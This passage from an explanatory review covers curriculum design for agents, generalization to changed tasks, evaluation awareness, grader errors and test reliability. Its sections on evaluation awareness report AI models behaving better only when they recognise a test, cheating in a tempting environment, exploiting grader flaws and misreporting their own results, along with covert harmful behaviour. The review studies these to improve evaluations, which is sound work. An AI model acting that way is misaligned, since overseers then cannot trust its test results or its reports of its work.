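3. The program subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best.
4. Reinforcement learning updates all three networks. The designer and the antagonist receive the regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

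A maze without an exit has a regret of 0 because both agents score 0, and a maze that both have mastered has a regret near 0. If the antagonist scores 0.8 and the protagonist 0.1, the regret is 0.7, and the designer network learns to build more mazes like it. When faster solutions earn more, the antagonist scores highest on easy mazes, so the designer does best with the easiest maze that the protagonist can't yet solve. The mazes get harder as the protagonist improves.

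Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on mazes designed by people. In a maze called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against the purely hostile designer and 0% for domain randomization. In another maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. PAIRED agents did clearly better in both mazes but still failed in most trials.

Choosing levels by regret also exposes failures on rare levels that an average score would hide. If the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is high wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so a designer that seeks high regret will choose those levels more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score on every mix of the available levels, however rare some of them were originally.

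Their experiments used two later methods that store and replay high-regret levels. When 1% of levels were distinguishing, all the regret-based methods trained a mouse that went to the cheese in the corner game, while domain randomization failed. When the researchers calculated regret exactly by solving each maze with a separate algorithm, the more flexible method worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

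Exact regret is rarely available, so it was estimated as the agent's best return so far on a level minus its current average. This estimate misses levels where the agent has never done well. In a game with keys and chests, the agent seldom got high returns by chance on the distinguishing levels, and the more flexible method did worse than plain randomization. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, also find that existing estimates miss challenging levels, and propose one that finds more of them. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead favors levels that the agent solves only some of the time, which are also the tasks GRPO can learn from.

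### Generated environments for language models

Developers now generate large numbers of environments for language-model agents. *Endless Terminals* (2026) describes a pipeline that writes terminal tasks, their starting files and their tests without human help. On tasks held out from training, ordinary reinforcement learning raised Llama 3.2 3B's score from 4.0% to 18.2% and Qwen2.5 7B's from 10.7% to 53.3%. Performance also improved on human-written benchmarks. *SETA* (2026) released more than 4,500 terminal environments and a method for adjusting their difficulty. *Agent World Model* (2026) generated 1,000 simulated everyday services backed by databases, and reports that agents trained only on these services achieved strong results on three outside benchmarks.

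Some of this work continues the research on regret. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) applies PAIRED's formula to training reasoning models. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes several methods that keep tasks near the limit of what an agent can do.

A large set of tasks can still have little of the variety that matters for distribution shift. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use "environment scaling" both for adding tasks under fixed rules and for building worlds with different rules. The harness, which is the software around the model, can also stay fixed across tasks, so *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies it during training too.

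In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent improves in environments it has not trained in. They trained Qwen2.5-7B in one of five environments at a time and tested it in all five. The table shows how many points its score changed.

| Trained in | Same environment | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | +57.9 | +4.8 |
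| SearchQA (questions with search results) | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting game) | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household chores) | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Scores rose by an average of about 41 points in the training environment and 3 points in other environments. After training in BabyAI, the model's score in WebShop fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Skills carried over well within a single environment. Training only on easy shopping tasks raised success on hard ones by 60 points. Xi and colleagues got better overall results by mixing environments, though the model was then no longer unfamiliar with the environments in the mix.

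### Practice on tasks that have changed

AGNI, the pipeline that breaks an assumption behind a successful solution, can produce training tasks as well as tests. Singh and colleagues used it to test whether training on changed environments helps more than additional ordinary training. They split 8,000 Endless Terminals tasks in half and made a changed version of every task in one half. They then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on three sets of 8,000 tasks.

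One set contained only original tasks. The "unpaired" set combined the changed tasks with originals of different tasks, and the "paired" set combined them with the originals of the same tasks. Singh and colleagues tested the models on separate tasks in both original and changed form. The last column shows the adaptation gap divided by the success rate on original tasks.

| Qwen3-8B | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Adaptation gap | Share of successes lost |
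|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 80% |
| Trained on originals only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 80% |
| Unpaired | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 51% |
| Paired | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 51% |
| Paired, prompted to name purposes | 61.3% | 32.6% | 28.7 | 47% |
| Paired, trained to name purposes | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 | 41% |

Ordinary training made the gap between original and changed tasks much wider, but only because the model succeeded on more of the original tasks. Both before and after training, it lost four fifths of its successes when the tasks changed. Training on changed tasks reduced the share lost to about half, with almost no effect on the original tasks. Pairing raised success on changed tasks by only 1.9 percentage points, or fewer than three of the 140 test tasks.

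In the last two rows, the model labels each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Asking for these labels only at test time helped a little. Training with them helped more, with the reward still based only on task success. When Singh and colleagues added rewards based on the labels, two versions barely changed success on changed tasks (38.0% and 38.8%), and a third, meant to encourage exploration after a diagnosis, cut it to 25.1%. Naming the purpose of each action seems to help the model reason, but rewarding the right labels can make it less likely to finish the task.

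Changing the training algorithm helped about as much as varying the tasks. With the ECHO algorithm, training on the original tasks alone raised success on changed tasks to 26.3%, nearly as high as GRPO reached with the unpaired set. *SPADE* (2026), which presents a method for generating environments, reviews earlier work and concludes that the design of the training curriculum matters at least as much as the choice of algorithm. This experiment is consistent with that conclusion.

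Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the kinds of change GPT-5.5 makes. On changed tasks from the harder TB-Lite set, the success rate was 2.7% after training on original tasks and 5.0% after training on paired ones, or about three and about six of the 118 tasks.

### The vase that training left out

Plaut argues that no amount of variety in training could prepare an agent for everything. The example is the coffee robot, which trained only at clear counters and then meets a vase. Robots that differed only in how they treat vases would have earned identical scores in training.

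The designer can add vases to the training environment, but that solves the problem only for vases. Someone would have to think of every other object that might stand on a counter and decide how much to penalize damage to it. The world also changes, so an agent may meet something that did not exist when it was trained. Plaut accepts that more diverse training probably helps, and argues only that it can't cover every situation.

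Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a general form of the problem. Suppose a rule assigns one of $k$ values to each of $n$ inputs, and a learner has seen the values for $m$ of them. Then $k^{n-m}$ rules fit what it has seen. For any unseen input, $k^{n-m-1}$ of those rules give each possible value, which is a share of $1/k$.

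In their example, inputs and outputs run from 0 to 18, and a learner has seen 4 go to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The natural guess is that every output equals its input, which sends 0 to 0. The remainder of $x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ after division by 19 also fits all three observations, but it sends 0 to 9. Experience with earlier problems doesn't remove the difficulty, because predicting the next problem from past ones is the same kind of learning task. A robot that has seen a thousand kinds of object therefore still needs some assumption to generalize to the next.

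The counting assumes that all rules are equally plausible, which nobody assumes in practice. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that a learner needs a built-in preference among rules, and they favor a preference for rules that are short to state given what the learner already has. They see preliminary evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate this. A language model controlling a robot has also been trained on a lot of text about vases, so only its coffee training lacks data on them, and it could sensibly guess that people want their vases whole. But that text can't show whether this owner cares about this vase, so that part of Plaut's argument still holds.

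Choosing environments by regret doesn't solve the problem by itself either. The designer network has to be able to place a vase on the counter, and the reward has to include a penalty for breaking it. Suppose the reward depends only on how soon the coffee is ready, and the quickest movement knocks the vase over. An antagonist that makes this movement gets more reward than a protagonist that goes around the vase, so a protagonist trained to reduce regret learns to knock it over too. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a reliable reward in the distinguishing levels, and that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases.

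### Learning to find out

A robot may not need to know what a vase is worth if it has learned to find out. A designer could put many kinds of object on the training counters, decide at random in each episode whether breaking them matters, and let the robot ask its owner. Suppose the robot loses 9 points for breaking an object in a third of the episodes and nothing in the rest, and loses 0.2 points for each question. Going ahead without asking then loses 3 points on average, so the robot does better by asking. Memorizing which objects matter wouldn't help, because that changes from one episode to the next.

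This would prepare the robot for a vase as long as it treats the vase as another object of unknown value. But that requires the robot to generalize, and it might instead learn to ask only about the kinds of objects it has practiced on. Plaut similarly wants agents to recognize unfamiliar situations and ask for help.

There is some evidence that habits of inquiry carry over to new situations. The Qwen3 32B model trained to ask about gaps in database tasks also asked better questions in programming tasks. In AGNI, training a model to label its inspections and diagnoses improved its success on changes it had not seen. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) aims to build such habits directly by putting the materials for general tasks inside a computer, so the model has to explore to find them. The near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026 show that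 leading models can work out the rules of games that come without instructions, although their developers may have trained them on similar games.

Other results suggest that training often teaches something narrower. The agents in Xi and colleagues' study improved only slightly outside their training environment, which is hard to explain if they had learned to investigate whatever world they were in. They also learned to take fewer steps. After training on easy BabyAI tasks, a 3-billion-parameter model needed 4.2 turns on average instead of 10.8. The researchers describe this as more efficient exploration, which is true in a familiar world. But if the shortest route always works in training, the reward also favors an agent that has stopped checking, and AGNI's strongest agents took extra turns when something had changed.

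Most of this evidence concerns facts that an agent can discover by looking around, such as a log file's encoding or what a key does in a game. The value of a vase depends on its owner, so an agent can't learn it by inspecting the counter. The database experiment comes closest to this case, because only a person could supply the missing details. A direct test would train a robot to ask about some kinds of object, leave other kinds out of training, and count how often the robot asks before touching an object of a kind it wasn't trained on.

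## Whether a good score shows careful behaviour

A robot that asks before touching an unfamiliar object may be tracking its own uncertainty. It may also have learned that the objects that matter in tests are usually glass, or have detected that it is being tested. All three explanations would produce the same score. To tell them apart, a designer has to change either the material or the signs of a test, keep everything else the same, and check whether the robot still asks.

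### Changing the cue and the flaw separately

In the opening quiz, a system could score 80 just by abstaining whenever a question contains a telltale phrase. The designer can detect this by putting the phrase in half of the familiar questions and half of the unfamiliar ones. The table shows how often two systems would then abstain.

| Question | System that tracks what it knows | System that follows the phrase |
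|---|---|---|
| Familiar, without the phrase | 0% | 0% |
| Familiar, with the phrase | 0% | 100% |
| Unfamiliar, without the phrase | 100% | 0% |
| Unfamiliar, with the phrase | 100% | 100% |

Real models usually abstain partly because the phrase appears and partly because the question is unfamiliar. The designer can compare how much each one raises the abstention rate.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) used a similar design to study how models judge sources, varying a source's presentation separately from its statistics. Replacing a minimal presentation with a plausible one raised the study's trust index by 0.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Replacing valid statistics with impossible ones changed the index by no more than 0.03 for any model. Reasoning before answering didn't help, and for Qwen3 32B it increased the effect of presentation from 0.11 to 0.24. If every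 bad source in a test were also badly presented, these models would appear to be good at spotting bad sources.

A rewording test instead keeps the flaw and changes the words around it. Wording can matter a lot. Moon's added line about the form of the reply made models abstain far more often. If a prompt changes two things at once, as ToolEmu's most effective one did, we can't tell which of them made the difference.

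### Separating care from capability

A stronger model makes fewer errors even if it never abstains, so it can outscore a more careful one. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 1 and an abstention scores 0, a model that answers all of 100 questions and gets 90 right scores 80. A model that answers 70 correctly and abstains on the 30 it would get wrong scores 70.

Kalai and colleagues reran SimpleQA and told models never to abstain, which suggests a way to separate the two. A tester can use such a run to find which questions a model answers correctly and which it gets wrong, then check how often the model declined each kind when allowed to abstain. The table gives a rough version of this comparison for two models of nearly equal ability.

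| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right when told never to abstain | 21.8% | 20.2% |
| Declined, of the questions it gets wrong | about 73% | at most 4% |
| Declined, of the questions it gets right | about 27% | about 0% |

These estimates assume that if a model gets a question right in one run, it would also get it right in the other. They show a large difference in caution between two models with about the same amount of knowledge.

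Models of unequal ability are harder to compare. A strong model answers most of the obscure questions correctly, so many of its errors may be on questions that look easy, where it has little reason to hesitate. It could then decline a smaller share of the questions it would get wrong than a weak model, without being any less careful. Scoring both models only on questions that both would get wrong at least compares them on the same questions.

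### How often models recognize a test

A model that passes these checks may still behave differently outside tests. One possible reason is evaluation awareness, the model's ability to recognize that it is in a test. Researchers measure this ability by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests, asking the model whether it is being tested, or examining its internal activations.

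Models' written remarks that they might be in a test became much more common in 2025. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported rates of 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. The rate also depends heavily on the test, since the same Sonnet model discussed the possibility of a test in up to a third of runs designed to catch scheming. In October 2025, Willison (2025) quoted Anthropic's explanation that it had not published Claude Haiku 4.5's full results on scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime because the model had often written that it recognized them as tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator has since declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize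 the evaluation.

Asking the model gives higher figures. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which kind each was. It measured how often a model gave a random test transcript a higher score than a random real one, where chance is 50%. Results ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted, assuming the models answer honestly.

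Surface cues affect this measurement too. Every model rated real conversations written by Claude models as more lifelike than those written by GPT or Gemini models. Which model wrote a conversation accounted for 11% of the variation in scores. A tester who compares Claude's real conversations with GPT's test transcripts would partly be measuring whether models can tell the two writing styles apart.

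A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of Claude Opus 4.6 to describe the model's activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. They checked descriptions from 50 points in each transcript for signs that the model believed it was in a test. These signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. But the method also misses cases. In the blackmail scenario, it found less awareness than the model had expressed in writing.

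cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. In 43% of Anthropic's automated audits, a judge with access to the model's internals concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

### Whether recognition changes behavior

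*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment in an environment built to tempt models into cheating. When a line added to the prompt identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Claude Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also exploited unintended flaws in the grader of an ordinary terminal task. One would expect these results from a model that behaves well mainly where it recognizes a trap. But the comparison comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

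Experiments on internal activations also suggest that models can behave better when they are aware of being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that suppressing this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made misaligned actions more likely in some cases. Hobbhahn likewise reports that removing awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it.

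Other studies found weak effects. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently in open models, though it examined behavior in depth in just one of them. Anthropic describes the effects on Claude Sonnet 5 as modest so far. The findings may conflict partly because the studies changed different things. A model may have already settled on a response by the time it writes a remark about a test, so the remark could make no difference even if recognizing the test does.

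*SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, suggests how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested could bias its score. On hazardous tasks with visible reasoning, models suspected a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of episodes in which they controlled the robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for most of these cases, acted unsafely in 24% of episodes when it suspected a test and 39% when it did not. If suspicion caused the whole difference, and the model never suspected a test in real use, it would act unsafely 39% of the time there. The measured rate would be 36% if the model suspected a test in 20% of episodes, and 27% if it did so in 80%.

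When a model suspects it is being tested and acts cautiously, the suspicion may not have caused the caution, because an obvious hazard could prompt both. Suspicion can also make a model less cautious. In one episode, the model considered that refusing might be the correct behavior in a test, then decided that it was probably expected to pour, and poured.

Most of this evidence concerns harmful actions and cheating. To check for a similar effect on caution, a designer could ask a model the same unanswerable questions with and without signs that it is being tested, and compare how often it abstains.

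### Making a test look like real work

Artificial environments are easy to recognize because they are tidy. A quiz question supplies only the facts needed, offers four lettered options and comes from someone who already knows the answer. Li and colleagues helped models classify transcripts with questions such as whether the requester seemed to know what a good response would look like and whether a subtly wrong answer would harm anyone. A container with only the files needed for one task has a similar weakness, since anything odd in it is probably there on purpose.

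One remedy is to make the prompts more realistic, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude do for eleven evaluations. For example, a chemistry question from GPQA became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to know which of four isomers it was. The measurements and the four candidates stayed the same. Internal signs that the model was aware of being tested fell or stayed level on all eleven evaluations, although several of the differences were within the noise.

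Adding realistic detail to a scenario may do little to reduce evaluation awareness. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness in open models depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario was. In *SayDo*, the models' outputs rarely mentioned that the world was simulated, even though the camera images were not photorealistic. Designers may therefore gain more by asking whether anyone would want the task done than by adding invented emails and company names.

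Designers can also start from real conversations. In a method OpenAI researchers proposed in 2025, the tester removes the last reply and has the model under test write a new one. The user's request is genuine, but it has no answer key, so someone still has to judge whether caution was appropriate. The earlier replies also remain, and Li and colleagues found that replacing up to nine of the final messages did not remove the influence of the model that wrote the original conversation.

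### Leaked questions and mistaken graders

A model that has seen a test question in training may remember the answer, or remember that the question has none and correctly decline without noticing any flaw. The usual protection against this is to keep the test set private. Texas A&M (2026) explains that Humanity's Last Exam keeps questions hidden so that models can't memorize the answers.

If a test has both public and private questions of the same difficulty, a higher score on the public ones suggests a leak. On a small test, this comparison can detect only large leaks. With 109 public questions, 435 private ones and a model that gets about 90% right, a gap of less than six points could easily be chance. Equal scores also don't rule out training on close imitations of the private questions, as the history of the ARC puzzles shows.

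Graders make mistakes too, and the usual check is for people to grade a sample by hand. People agreed with the model judge on 88% of a sample in AbstentionBench and 93% in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026). How much the remaining errors matter depends on how common the behavior is. Suppose the true rate of a behavior is $r$, the judge detects it with probability $s$, and it raises a false alarm on a share $f$ of the other cases. The measured rate is

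$$m = rs + (1-r)f.$$

With $r = 2\%$, $s = 97\%$ and $f = 3\%$, the measured rate is 4.9%, more than twice the true rate, even though the judge is right 97% of the time.

Combining many judgments can make this worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues agreed with their grader on 97% of 186 descriptions, but they counted a transcript as showing awareness if the grader flagged any of its 50 descriptions. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of descriptions, independently of one another, it would wrongly flag $1 - 0.97^{50}$, or 78%, of transcripts from real use. It flagged only 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both about designing evaluations, which is better evidence that false alarms were rare than the agreement figure is.

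Human checks can fail as well. While skimming runs that a grader had marked as cheating, peralice at first took Fable 5.2's account of its work at face value and suspected bugs in the grader. But the code used different numbers from the ones the model had reported. A person who audits a grader has to inspect the model's work as well as its account of that work.

### Asking the same easy question again

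Most tests run each question once, which can hide an unreliable model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tests whether models get easy questions right every time. Its 544 prompts cover 20 basic skills and come in families of four, each with a seed question and three close variants. In one prompt, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and has to say how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

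The benchmark compares a ceiling, which gives credit for succeeding at least once in several attempts, with a floor, which requires success across repeated runs and variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right and reached a ceiling of 100%, but their floor averaged 85.8%. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest floor, at 92.4%. The gap between ceiling and floor ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

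A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each attempt has only an 89% chance of getting four in a row right and a 61% chance of getting sixteen in a row. Another model could have the same 97% accuracy by always failing the same 3% of questions and always getting the rest right. Running a question again would expose many of the first model's errors, because its answers would disagree. The second model might give the same wrong answer every time, so a check that detects doubt by comparing answers, like the one Kalai and colleagues used, would miss the error.

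Models may find it hard to detect their errors on Humanity's First Exam by thinking longer. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. Kelly and colleagues define reliability as consistently correct output, so a model that admitted it couldn't make out a visual detail such as steam would do no better than one that guessed wrong.

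These figures overstate how often models fail on ordinary easy questions. At least one of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, had to fail each seed question at least once in four attempts. The researchers also wanted failures that people would find absurd. About a fifth of the prompts are public, so outsiders can inspect them, but developers can also train on them.

### From test scores to errors in use

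There is little direct evidence on whether scores on tests of uncertainty predict errors in real use. The nearest evidence is about capability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, including the two models at the top of its capabilities index. High test scores therefore did not guarantee acceptable work, but the result doesn't show whether models that abstain well in tests also flag doubtful work on real tasks.

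Humanity's First Exam is connected to real use because its categories grew out of failures that people had shared on social media. These posts show that an error happens but not how often, because people rarely post correct answers. Live forecasting is closer to real use, because it asks real questions and the answers are graded against what happens. But good calibration on elections and interest rates may not carry over to a user's medical question, just as calibration training transferred only partly between question sets.

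A direct study would rank models by their scores on a test of uncertainty, then count how often each gives a confident wrong answer in a sample of real conversations. It would need many models, because with only seven, the correlation between the two rankings would have to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Newer models also tend to do better on almost everything, so the two measures can rise together even if neither has much to do with caution. Comparing models of similar accuracy would be more informative. If the test measures caution, the models that are more cautious on it should also give fewer confident wrong answers in real conversations.
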